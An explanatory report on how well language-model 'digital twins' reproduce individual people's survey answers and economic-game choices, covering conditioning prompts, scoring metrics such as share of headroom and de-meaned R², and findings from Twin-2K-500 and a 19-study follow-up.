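# Simulated people's survey answers and their choices: how well language models reproduce what individuals say and what they do

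## What simulated people are and how they are tested

A simulated person is a large language model whose prompt contains information about one real individual and an instruction to respond as that individual would. Social scientists and market researchers use simulated people to try out survey questions, products and experiments before, or instead of, testing them on humans. The researchers test a simulation by asking the model and the individual the same questions and comparing their answers. Some questions are about what the individual believes or is like, and others require a choice, sometimes with real money at stake.

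In an invented example, a conservative 50-year-old woman in Ohio who goes to church regularly has filled in a long questionnaire. A researcher pastes all her answers into a model's prompt except the one about whether sex before marriage is always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. She had ticked "wrong only sometimes". If the model picks that option, the researcher counts a match. Any other answer counts as a miss, however close it is to hers.

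The same woman also played a dictator game, in which she received $5 and decided how much of it to give to a stranger, who had no say. She gave $1. The model, answering as her, gave nothing. For choices like this, researchers usually measure how far the model's answer is from the person's instead of counting exact matches. The model was off by $1 out of a possible $5, an error of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

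### Building a simulated person

Many studies call a simulated person a "digital twin". The information that goes into the prompt is called the conditioning data. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes inputs ranging from a handful of demographic facts to hundreds of answers per person, supplied as typed surveys, conversation transcripts or voice files, and notes that none captures a person completely. Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, cover most of that range in one project. Their simulations with the least data use a few sentences giving the participant's ideology, party, race, gender and age, while those with the most use the transcript of a two-hour interview and the participant's survey answers.

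The rest of the prompt is short. Park and colleagues tell the model that it is simulating a specific real survey respondent and should answer exactly as that person would, using only what it can infer about them. The conditioning data follow, then up to four questions with their answer options, then a machine-readable format for the replies. In *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered some 500 questions, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) use a similar instruction and add that the model should remain consistent with the person's previous answers. This is sensible for predicting attitudes but less obviously right for predicting choices, since people do not always act in line with what they have said about themselves. Other details vary by study. For example, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) asks the model all the withheld questions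 at once and requests the reply again, up to ten times, if a program cannot parse it.

A test of prediction is valid only if the model hasn't been given the answer. Toubia and colleagues split each participant's record into three files. One holds the answers that go into the prompt, another holds the answers the model has to predict, and the third holds the same person's replies to those same questions some weeks later, which show how far people agree with themselves. Answers to related questions can also reveal the target. If someone rates herself as talkative, for example, that largely reveals that she is outgoing, so when Park and colleagues predict a personality trait they remove every answer that bears on it. They also dropped 27 survey questions from the test because their interview asked for nearly the same information.

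Results can also leak through a model's training data, and this kind of leak is harder to prevent. Many textbooks and articles describe classic experiments, so a model may have been trained on their results. It could then reproduce those results without using anything in the prompt about the individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* about earlier tests that relied on well-known studies.

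The method described so far does not alter the model itself. Developers have already trained a base model to predict text and then turned it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. A simulated person is therefore usually an assistant playing a part. Peng and colleagues list post-training as one possible source of opinions that a twin expresses but its human counterpart does not hold.

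Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means further training its weights, the numbers that determine its output, on specific data, here usually human responses. Park and colleagues fine-tune an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers to the questions under test, then have it predict the answers of participants it has not seen. Such a model has an advantage over a prompted one because it has learned how people in general answer those questions, so a fair comparison has to treat fine-tuned and prompted models separately.

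### Surveys, lotteries and experiments

The General Social Survey (GSS) is a long-running survey of American adults that covers subjects such as government spending, race relations and belief in God. Researchers who test simulations favour its core module, the questions asked in every round. Most of these questions, such as the one about sex before marriage, have a fixed list of answers.

The usual instrument for personality is the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Participants rate statements that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who...", such as "is talkative" or "tends to be disorganized", from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Averaging the relevant ratings gives a score for each of five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The extraversion score, for example, averages eight ratings, with the scale reversed for statements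 that indicate low extraversion, such as "is reserved". The replies to both instruments are stated answers, meaning that the reply participants choose has no consequences for them.

Lottery tasks measure how people respond to risk. A simple one offers a choice between $5 for certain and a coin flip that pays $12 or nothing. The coin flip is worth $6 on average, so a player who takes the $5 gives up an average of $1 to avoid the risk. By varying the sums and the odds, a researcher can estimate how strongly someone avoids risk or, if the lottery can also take money away, how strongly they avoid losses. Twin-2K-500 contains both kinds of task.

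Replicated experiments compare groups rather than individuals. In one of the five that Park and colleagues use, participants read about a nursing-home employee who switched patients' medications. Half read that the employee did it on purpose, and half that it was an accident. Everyone then chooses which tasks to do next, and researchers measure whether the first version leads more people to choose a task about blame and punishment. Each participant reads only one version, so there is no measured individual effect for the model to match. Researchers run the same experiment on the simulated people and compare the difference between their two groups with the difference among the humans. The simulations could get that difference right while mixing up who chose what, or predict most individuals well and still exaggerate the difference.

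### The economic games

In economic games, one person's choice affects what others earn. The stakes below are the ones Park and colleagues used, except in the ultimatum game, which they did not include. Toubia and colleagues include that game and test both roles, but the $10 stake here is only an illustration.

| Game and role | Rules | Example | Choice that earns the player most |
|---|---|---|---|
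| Dictator game | The dictator divides $5 with a stranger, who cannot object. | Giving $2 leaves the dictator $3. | Give nothing. |
| Trust game, first mover | The first mover has $3 and sends any part of it to a second mover. The experimenter triples the amount sent. | Sending $2 gives the second mover $6. If $3 comes back, the first mover ends with $4. | Send nothing, unless the second mover will return more than a third of the tripled sum. |
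| Trust game, second mover | The second mover decides how much of the tripled sum to return. | Returning $3 out of $6 leaves $3. | Return nothing. |
| Public goods game | Four players have $4 each and put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. | If all contribute everything, each ends with $8. If one keeps her $4 and the others contribute everything, she ends with $10 and they end with $6. | Contribute nothing. |
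| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. | Both cooperate: $6 each. Both defect: $4 each. One defects alone: $8 for the defector, $2 for the other. | Defect. |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | The proposer offers a responder a share of $10. | If the responder accepts an offer of $3, the proposer keeps $7. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. | Make the smallest offer that the responder will accept. |
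| Ultimatum game, responder | The responder accepts or rejects the offer. | Accepting $1 earns $1. Rejecting it earns nothing. | Accept any offer above zero. |

In most of these roles, the last column is true no matter what the other players do. A player who puts a dollar in the public pot gets back 50 cents after the dollar is doubled and shared. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns $2 more than cooperating whether the other player cooperates or not.

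To earn the most, the first mover in the trust game and the proposer in the ultimatum game have to predict what the other player will do. Suppose a proposer is dividing $10, and half of all responders would reject an offer of $1 but all would accept $4. Offering $1 then earns the proposer $4.50 on average, while offering $4 earns $6. The textbook answers are to send nothing in the trust game and to offer almost nothing in the ultimatum game. They assume that the other player also wants to earn as much as possible, so they can be poor advice when real people don't behave that way.

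It also matters whether a choice is incentivised, meaning that it changes how much the participant receives. Park and colleagues told participants that one of the games, picked at random, would determine a bonus of up to $10. Toubia and colleagues describe a fixed payment of $37 for completing all four waves of the study, so the choices in their games appear to be hypothetical. For some tasks this may make little difference. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) reports that people choose between sooner and later rewards in the same way whether or not the rewards are paid out. It warns against extending this result to risk or to games about sharing, and notes that real money clearly matters in sharing games. A simulation that matches hypothetical giving may therefore still be wrong about actual giving.

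The last column of the table is also needed to define hyper-rationality, the tendency of simulated people to choose the earnings-maximising or correct option more often than the real people do. The model that kept all $5 when the woman gave away $1 erred in this direction, though one error does not establish a tendency. In tasks with a correct answer, knowledge or calculation can produce the same kind of error. For example, if 70 percent of the balls in an urn are red and each ball is put back after it is drawn, guessing red every time is right 70 percent of the time. Many people instead guess red about seven times in ten, which is right only 58 percent of the time. A model that always guesses red uses the best strategy but does not reproduce these people's choices. The term also uses "rational" in a narrow sense, since a woman who gives a stranger a dollar because she wants the stranger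 to have it has made no mistake.

### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Survey fidelity is how closely a simulated person's answers match the real person's on questions the model was not shown. Behavioural fidelity is how closely the simulated person's choices match the real person's in the same situation. This report is about the gap between the two, and researchers have generally found that behavioural fidelity is lower.

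That gap is separate from the one between what a real person says and does. The two academic traditions behind these tests use the word "preference" differently. Survey researchers ask people for their preferences, whereas economists, as *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) explains, use the term for the choices people make. A simulated person's words and actions can also fail to match. For example, it may describe itself as generous and then keep everything.

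Suppose the woman from Ohio says in a survey that she would give a stranger $2 out of $5, and then gives $1. A model that says $2 and gives $2 is consistent with itself and matches her survey answer, but it gets her behaviour wrong. A model that says $2 and gives $1 is a more faithful simulation because it reproduces her inconsistency. So testing whether a model acts on its stated beliefs cannot, alone, establish whether it acts like her, and neither can testing whether it acts like people in general. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) separates fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness. A model that gave every stranger $1 might look human while revealing nothing about her.

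These distinctions matter in practice once such a system becomes a delegate, meaning that it acts for a person (its principal) by making offers, buying things or voting, instead of answering questions about them. Peng and colleagues mention negotiating, working and even dating on a person's behalf among the uses people envision for digital twins. If the developer has only compared survey answers, the principal has no direct evidence of how the delegate will spend their money.

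## How to score a simulated person against the real one

The same simulated people can do well on one score and badly on another. Toubia and colleagues reported that their digital twins were 88 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Peng and colleagues put new questions to the same people and their twins, and found an average correlation of only 0.197 between the two sets of answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, attribute this apparent contradiction to the scores. A twin can be accurate by answering as most people would, but the correlation that Peng and colleagues used is high only when the twins' answers differ from person to person as the real answers do.

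### Matches and errors

In the formulas that follow, h is the human's answer, s is the simulated answer, and n is the number of answers under comparison. The simplest score counts identical answers:

exact-match accuracy = (number of answers where s = h) ÷ n

Two models can have the same accuracy even if only one of them distinguishes between individuals. Suppose seven out of ten people tick "not wrong at all" for sex before marriage and three tick "always wrong". A model that predicts "not wrong at all" for all ten scores 70 percent. A model that correctly predicts "always wrong" for all three, but wrongly predicts it for three of the other seven, also scores 70 percent.

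For numerical answers, the usual score is the average distance between the two:

mean absolute error (MAE) = sum of |s − h| ÷ (n × range)

The error is the difference between the simulated and real answers, divided by the range of the scale, which is the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. Many studies subtract the error from 1 and call the result accuracy. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, the error is one sixth and the accuracy is 0.833. Even random guesses can score high on this measure, and they reached 0.629 in the studies by Peng and colleagues.

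A constant baseline, which predicts the same answer for everyone, does better than random guessing and can be hard to beat. Suppose five people give away 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 of their stake in a dictator game. Predicting the mean, 0.3, for everyone gives an average error of 0.24, while predicting the median, 0.5, gives 0.20. A simulation with an average error of 0.22 would therefore beat the mean baseline but not the median baseline.

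For absolute error, the right baseline is the median, because no constant has a lower error. For exact matches the best constant is the most common answer, and for squared error it is the mean. The choice of baseline can change a conclusion. Park and colleagues compare their results on economic games with the sample mean, which has an error of 0.28. Their fine-tuned models reached 0.24 and 0.25 while giving nearly everyone the same answer, so much of that improvement may come from predicting a better constant.

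### Correlations across questions and across people

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(s − s̄)(h − h̄) ÷ √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²]

Here s̄ and h̄ are the averages of the simulated and human answers, and Σ is the sum over all pairs. The meaning of r depends on which answers go into it. If the data form a table with a row for each person and a column for each question, a researcher can correlate along a row or down a column.

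Correlating along a row compares one person's answers to many questions with the simulated answers to those questions. Suppose a person chose 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in three games, and the average choices were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The averages contain nothing about that person, but they correlate perfectly with the person's choices (r = 1) because some games draw larger choices than others from almost everyone. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated correlations this way in the 2024 version of their study and got much higher values than Peng's team did. Ahn and colleagues tested for this problem in data from 1,567 participants. The other participants' average answers correlated 0.415 with a person's own answers, while the answers of that person's twin correlated only 0.350.

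Correlating down a column compares many people's answers to one question with their simulations' answers. This score measures only how well the model tells people apart, because a prediction that is the same for everyone has no correlation with anything. But it ignores the size of the answers. Suppose three people give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and their simulations give 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation is again perfect, but the average error is 0.4, three times what it would be if the model had predicted 0.5 for everyone. A model acting on these people's behalf could rank them correctly by generosity and still give away far too little of their money.

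A model can also achieve a high correlation across people by predicting only group differences. Suppose two men give answers of 0.2 and 0.4, and two women give 0.6 and 0.8. A model that predicts 0.3 for every man and 0.7 for every woman has a correlation of 0.89 with their answers, even though it cannot distinguish between the two men or between the two women.

### The retest and the share of headroom gained

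Because people do not answer consistently, researchers judge simulations against a retest benchmark, which is how closely people match their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues asked again after two weeks, and for Twin-2K-500 the median gap was about four weeks. The length of the gap affects how consistent people appear. Park and colleagues compared their retest with published reliability estimates from the General Social Survey's panels, which interview the same people two years apart. The two-week participants were more consistent on 108 of the 131 shared questions. Some opinions change over two years, but people may also remember their earlier answers after only two weeks.

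The usual way to use the benchmark is to divide:

relative accuracy = simulation accuracy ÷ retest accuracy

The twins' relative accuracy of 88 percent is 71.72 divided by 81.72. Random guessing scored 59.17 on the same tasks, or a relative accuracy of 72 percent. So a reader who takes 88 percent to mean that the twins captured most of what there is to know about these people will badly overestimate the twins.

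A better comparison starts from the constant baseline. The share of headroom gained is the simulation's improvement over that baseline, divided by the retest's improvement over it:

share of headroom gained = (baseline error − simulation error) ÷ (baseline error − retest error)

For accuracy, where higher is better, both subtractions are reversed. A share of 1 means that the simulation does as well as the person's own earlier answers, a share of 0 means that it does no better than giving everyone the same answer, and a negative share means that it does worse than that.

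The share of headroom is useful for comparing surveys with games because it allows for how predictable each task is and how consistently people perform it, and because the units cancel out. Suppose that on a survey a constant prediction scores 60 percent, a simulation 70 and the retest 80, while in a game the corresponding errors are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.20. Relative accuracy is 88 percent for the survey and 95 percent for the game, so the game looks better predicted. But the share of headroom is higher for the survey, at 50 percent compared with 20 percent for the game. In Park and colleagues' results, relative accuracy is about 92 percent for the General Social Survey and 90 percent for the games, but the share of headroom is about two-thirds for the survey and slightly below zero for the games.

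This measure is unstable when people's retests are barely better than the constant, because small errors in any of the three scores then change the share a lot. In Park and colleagues' games, the difference between baseline and retest is only 0.07, so a change of 0.01 in the simulation's error moves the share by 14 percentage points. The share also depends on the choice of constant. Using the median instead of the mean in those games could only lower the simulations' share. Finally, a share of matches gained on a survey is not quite the same quantity as a share of distance gained in a game, though both are percentages.

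A very good simulation could also predict a person's choices better than the retest does, and so gain more than all of the headroom. If someone usually gives 0.4 but gives 0.3 one day and 0.5 another, her first choice misses her second by 0.2, while a prediction of 0.4 misses it by only 0.1.

The baseline, which predicts the same answer for everyone, may also be unfair to a prompted simulation, because it uses other people's answers to the question and the simulation has seen none. A simulation that does worse than this baseline may still be useful for a question nobody has answered yet. Park and colleagues avoid this problem in a related measure, the share of the gap closed, by starting from their demographic simulations instead of a constant answer. That measure shows how much extra information about a person helps, but not whether the simulation beats predicting the same answer for everyone.

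### Separating the person from the question

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents. Only six of them compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions in support of using such simulations, and none of the six reported a baseline that gave everyone the average answer. Ahn and colleagues supplied it for four public datasets, and then asked which part of a person's answer the simulations were missing. They split each answer into four parts:

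answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to the question. The person signal is how far someone's answers tend to be above or below other people's across all the questions, and the person-by-item signal is whatever else is stable about their answer to this one. Noise is the part that changes when they answer again. For example, a woman might answer 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, when the average answer to that question is 60. If she usually answers 5 points higher than other people, and is reliably another 7 points higher on this question, the remaining 3 points are noise.

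To score the simulations without the item mean, Ahn and colleagues subtract it from both the human and the simulated answers:

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (h − item mean) with (s − item mean)]²

They compute this over all people and questions in a dataset together. The result is the share of the variation between people that a straight-line prediction from the simulated answers could explain.

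The table gives their results. For the American National Election Studies (ANES), a political survey, they use old predictions from GPT-3. SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments. Its model is a version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on 170 of them, with the other 40 held out for testing. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and is comparable only within a row, because the studies calculate it differently.

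| Dataset and model | Simulation's accuracy | Accuracy of the item mean | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The average answer of other participants scored higher than the simulation every time, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points. The median would probably have scored higher still, since these scores mostly use absolute error. In Twin-2K-500, the simulation reached 89 percent of the retest accuracy of 81.63, but its share of headroom was about −48 percent. Ahn and colleagues call such models item-mean surrogates.

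The models do use some information about the individual. Ahn and colleagues randomly matched each mega-study participant with another participant's predictions 10,000 times, and de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036 percent, compared with 4.44 percent for the correct pairs. Some simulations also do at least as well as a constant, as Park and colleagues' did on the General Social Survey. Their simulation used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than any in the table, but it also used different questions and different information about each person, so it is hard to say which made the difference.

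Inconsistent answers do not explain the low figures. Ahn and colleagues used the retests in Twin-2K-500 to separate stable signal from noise, and found that 61.2 percent of the variation around the item means was stable and 38.8 percent was noise. The stable share consisted of 6.4 percentage points of person signal and 54.8 of person-by-item signal, about 8.5 times as much. If noise is unpredictable, the best possible de-meaned R² is 61.2 percent, and the simulation's 5.28 percent is about 9 percent of that.

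The simulation recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers recovered 88 percent of the first and 58 percent of the second, short of 100 because those answers contain noise too. Much of what distinguishes one person from another is therefore predictable in principle, but it is specific to particular questions, and a general description of someone helps only if it is relevant to the question.

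For the mega-study, Ahn and colleagues estimate that the simulations recovered 9 percent of the person-by-item signal. This estimate is weaker because the participants answered only once, so the calculation assumes that their answers were as stable as those in Twin-2K-500.

### More information, regression and fine-tuning

Giving the model more information about the person improved its predictions, but only slightly. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² was 0.10 percent with no information about the participant, 2.19 percent with demographics, and 4.44 percent with the full survey record. Other models with the full record, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 2.19 and 3.44 percent.

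The survey records contain usable information that the prompted language models missed. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise, to some participants' records and their answers to each question. They then used it to predict other people's answers. Its de-meaned R² was 9.00 percent in the mega-study and 15.35 percent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language models' scores. The comparison is unequal because the language models were not given other participants' answers to learn from, and Ahn and colleagues present the regression only as a reference. But 15.35 percent is only a quarter of the stable signal, so the rest may not be in the records, or not in a form that a linear model can use.

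In the two datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model was worse at predicting who would say what. In the mega-study, the person-by-item signal that GPT-4.1 recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percent of the variation around the item means. In Twin-2K-500, the signal that GPT-4.1-mini recovered fell from 5.67 to 0.52 percent. Fine-tuning did make the spread of GPT-4.1's answers more realistic, raising it from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread on a typical question. A researcher who checked only the spread would have concluded that the training had worked, even though the model had become worse at predicting both individual differences and average answers.

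The decline in the mega-study may have occurred partly because the fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 did not cover the questions asked. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model scored 7.57 percent on the studies it had trained on but 0.73 percent on the other 40. The version in the table, trained with a different method, scored 3.65 and 1.83 percent respectively, while GPT-4o-mini, with no such training, scored 1.77 percent on the 40 new studies. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model had trained on the test questions, so its results may not carry over to new questions either.

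### Political opinions and the other 29 items

In Twin-2K-500, the simulation recovered a tenth of the person-by-item signal, mostly from one kind of question. Ahn and colleagues analysed 49 items from the dataset. In ten, participants say whether they support various policies, and in another ten they estimate how much of the public supports the same policies. The other 29 are listed in the appendix only as "remaining items". The figures in the next table are percentages of the variation around the item means within each set.

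| Items | Stable person-by-item signal | Recovered by the person's earlier answers | Recovered by the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on the person's own support for policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 on estimated public support | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| 29 remaining items | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The simulation recovered roughly a quarter of the available signal on people's own policy views but less than 1 percent on the remaining items, even though people were nearly as distinctive on those. The prompts included each participant's party and ideology, which are obvious clues to policy views. Similarly, in the ANES results, the simulations explained about 19 percent of the variation in party identification and 21 percent in ideology, but only 0.05 percent in patriotism. Ahn and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the prompts lacked the relevant information for the other items or the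 model failed to use it.

The 29 items are not choices with consequences, so comparing 13.4 with 0.4 does not show the gap between what people say and what they do. The number of items matches one set of tasks in Toubia and colleagues' list of repeated questions. Eight appear to be ratings of how risky or beneficial various things are, such as bicycles. The other 21 appear to be versions of five classic judgement problems. In these, participants rate, for example, whether a physician was right to operate, whether to ban a foreign car, how likely it is that a woman is a bank teller, and how strongly they prefer a risky option to a safe one. The last is closest to a choice, but it is hypothetical and participants answer on a six-point scale.

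The ultimatum, trust and dictator games could not serve as tests here because the twins' prompts already contained the participants' decisions. Ahn and colleagues' main analysis also includes only questions with an ordered scale and fixed endpoints, so it leaves out yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a product at a given price. When they included all 126 available items, de-meaned R² was 6.16 percent instead of 5.28, but they did not report the decisions separately.

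## New experiments run on real people and their digital twins

Researchers at Columbia University have tested the same group of Americans and their digital twins in two rounds. The first round used well-known experiments on biased judgement, whose results were probably in a model's training data. The second consisted of 19 new studies, many of which used material written for the study.

### Classic biases in Twin-2K-500

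Toubia and colleagues began the first round, Twin-2K-500, with 2,509 people in January 2025. Of these, 2,058 completed all four survey waves, spending nearly two and a half hours on average. The first three waves contained 500 questions, including 279 on personality, 85 on knowledge and reasoning, 34 on economic preferences and 14 on demographics. The fourth wave repeated the other 88, of which 48 came from 16 experiments on biased judgement and 40 asked whether the participant would buy a product at a given price. The twins had to predict each person's answers to those 88 questions from their answers to the rest.

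The twins' accuracy of 72 percent, which is 88 percent of the participants' own retest accuracy, mostly reflects how well they reproduced people's answers to judgement problems. The personality questions and economic games were in the prompts, not the test, and the test's only ordinary opinion questions concerned ten policies. Toubia and colleagues average accuracy over 17 tasks and do not report separate averages for opinions and decisions.

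Ahn and colleagues found that the twins captured differences between people best on policy questions, but even there the twins' overall level of support could be wrong. About 45 percent of the participants supported more deportations of people living in the United States illegally, compared with 26 percent of the twins. The twins' purchase decisions were more sensible. They bought less as prices rose, as people do, although this pattern did not hold when a product was free.

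Toubia and colleagues also checked whether the twins showed the same biases as people in general. In 11 of the 16 experiments, two or more groups read different versions of a problem, and the bias appears as a difference between the groups' answers. The participants showed the expected difference in ten of these experiments, and the twins fully reproduced it in five. The remaining five experiments look for a pattern in everyone's answers, and the twins matched people in two of them.

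Many of the failures occurred because the twins gave the correct answer. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins answered 54, while only about 10 percent of the participants did. In a guessing task like the one with the red balls, the twins always used the best strategy, which people used about 30 percent of the time. Another question described a vaccine that kills 5 percent of those who take it but prevents a flu that kills 10 percent of patients. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of the twins.

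Other failures are harder to call rational. People planned more purchases after spending money they could not recover, while the twins planned fewer. In a pair of lottery problems designed to reveal inconsistent choices, every twin took the safer option in both versions. Those choices are consistent, as the standard theory of rational choice requires, but people were split, and the twins' choices cannot be used to predict which people would take the risk.

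These results come from one model, GPT-4.1-mini. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave the same tasks to six other models. Accuracy ranged only from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, but the number of effects reproduced ranged from 5 to 11 out of 16. They compared each effect with the results from the Twin-2K-500 participants rather than the original experiments, so their counts mean something slightly different from Toubia's. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most effects but ranked fourth in accuracy, so a researcher choosing a model by accuracy would not have picked it.

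All six models still used the best strategy in the guessing task. For about half the tasks, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was no higher than random answers could produce.

Zhang and Ma had more success with personality. Twins whose prompts included answers related to the Big Five traits predicted people's trait ratings better than twins with only demographics, and adding the rest of the record helped little. But more than half of the items had a significantly different relationship to their trait in the twins' ratings than in people's, often because the twins' ratings followed the trait too closely. For example, a generally outgoing person may still dislike parties, but a twin is less likely to have such exceptions.

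They also tested whether twins respond to changing circumstances, using a survey repeated during the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling three of the models the date or describing current events changed their accuracy by at most half a percentage point, even though the models usually recognised the dates and events when asked about them.

### Nineteen new studies

For the second round, Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back between April and June 2025, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one of the 19 studies. The topics included hiring algorithms, luxury goods, political donations and fake news. Before collecting the data, the researchers preregistered their plans and the 164 outcomes they would measure. Each twin, this time based on GPT-4.1, received all of its human counterpart's earlier answers, including those from the economic games and bias experiments.

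The next table compares these twins with versions that had less information. The correlations are across people.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given the full record were only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a model with no information about the person, and their difference in accuracy from a model given only demographics was not statistically significant. The full record helped the model rank people, but the correlation remained low.

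Even with no information about anyone, the model reached a correlation of 0.080, because participants in many of the studies saw different versions of a question and the model answered each version differently. This probably raises the correlation of the full twins too, in which case 0.197 overstates how much they captured about individuals.

The twins' averages also missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that a researcher who asked only ten people would make an error about as large.

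We cannot tell from the mega-study whether the twins did worse on actions than on opinions. Peng and colleagues label 123 outcomes as preferences, 44 as intentions and 33 as attitudes, and many outcomes have more than one label. No label identifies knowledge questions or choices with real consequences. The table below sorts some of the studies by what participants had to do.

| Kind of response | Task | Result |
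|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Rate how much online advertising practices violate privacy | Twins ranked the practices much as people did, but individual scores were almost uncorrelated. |
| Attitude | Rate the fairness of aiming advertisements at demographic groups | Twins' averages closely matched people's. |
| Attitude | Judge someone who donates to both political parties | People disapproved, while twins were more lenient. |
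| Intention | Say which news articles they would share | Twins gave weight to a source's trustworthiness, while people did not. |
| Hypothetical choice | Choose between products when a decoy is present | The decoy swayed people but not twins. |
| Knowledge | Answer questions about fees and surcharges | Twins were much more accurate than people. |
| Performance | Come up with creative ideas | Judges rated the twins' ideas as more creative and less varied in quality. |
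| Choice with money at stake | None described | |

Most of the 164 outcomes are stated answers, and 142 use rating scales, so the low correlation mainly shows that the twins are poor at predicting what people say. Evidence that twins predict behaviour poorly therefore does not by itself show that behaviour is harder to predict than opinions.

Correlations for stated answers tended to be lower when one answer was more socially acceptable, when the question asked for a positive or negative evaluation, and when the subject was political. The political result seems at odds with the twins' relative success on policies in Twin-2K-500. One possible reason is that party and ideology, which the prompts included, predict someone's view of deportation better than their view of a company that donates to both parties.

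GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro did not significantly outperform GPT-4.1. The records may be part of the difficulty. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, to predict each outcome from the same records, using up to 650 other participants' answers to that question. The correlation between its predictions and the actual outcomes stayed below 0.29.

XGBoost needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation, but only about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins needed no such answers, which is an advantage for a question that nobody has answered yet, but a modest one if a researcher can survey 200 people cheaply.

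### Five distortions

After seeing these results, Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors and described five: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality. They did not preregister these as hypotheses, so the five are better read as explanations to test than as confirmed causes.

Insufficient individuation means the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In an extreme case, nearly all the twins reported that their father had completed only high school.

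A narrow spread can be appropriate for predicting individuals, however, because a forecaster who knows little about someone should stay close to the average. If the correlation between predictions and answers is 0.2, the predictions with the lowest squared error vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. The twins' answers varied much more than that, which helps explain why extra information improved their correlation without improving their accuracy. But for a researcher using the twins to represent a population, their answers vary too little and will make people seem to agree more than they do.

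The evidence for stereotyping is that twins with the full record answered more like demographic-only twins (an average distance of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than like the people they represented (0.252). This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people's answers contain noise that no twin could match, while both kinds of twin come from the same model. In the study of fees, the twins exaggerated how much liberal participants supported regulation, which is a more direct example of stereotyping.

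The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, a pattern called representation bias. A good average score can therefore hide poor results for, say, a very conservative person who never finished high school.

The twins were more likely than people to think that others are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. They also objected less to hiring algorithms and online tracking. These ideological biases were not simply left or right. Peng and colleagues suggest that they may come from post-training, the training text or a developer's standing instructions to the model.

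The twins were most clearly hyper-rational on questions with a right answer. They showed near-perfect knowledge of fees and recommendation algorithms, and they chose the textbook response to problems about using numbers in business far more often than people did. This happened even though the prompt had told the model to allow for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty and biases.

Peng and colleagues also say the twins failed to reproduce two irrational patterns in product choice, the attraction effect and the compromise effect, but only the first was a failure. The attraction effect occurs when a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, and people showed it while the twins did not. Neither group showed the compromise effect, a preference for the middle option, so the twins matched people on it.

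This evidence concerns the "correct" half of hyper-rationality and does not show that the twins are selfish. On questions about trust and taxes, the twins' answers sounded more generous than people's. The mega-study did not test whether the twins would keep more money in a dictator game.

### Famous experiments and unfamiliar ones

In famous experiments, the twins were sometimes more biased than people and showed an effect that the participants lacked. Peng and colleagues attribute this to leakage from the training data.

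Their clearest example is the default effect, the tendency to stay with whichever option applies if one does nothing. They tested it with organ donation, the subject of a well-known 2003 paper, and with a green energy plan. People showed the effect for energy but not for organ donation, while their digital twins showed the reverse, with a strong effect for organ donation and none for energy.

Peng and colleagues describe the energy version as new but cite a 2008 study of green energy defaults, so the difference may be between a very famous experiment and a less famous one.

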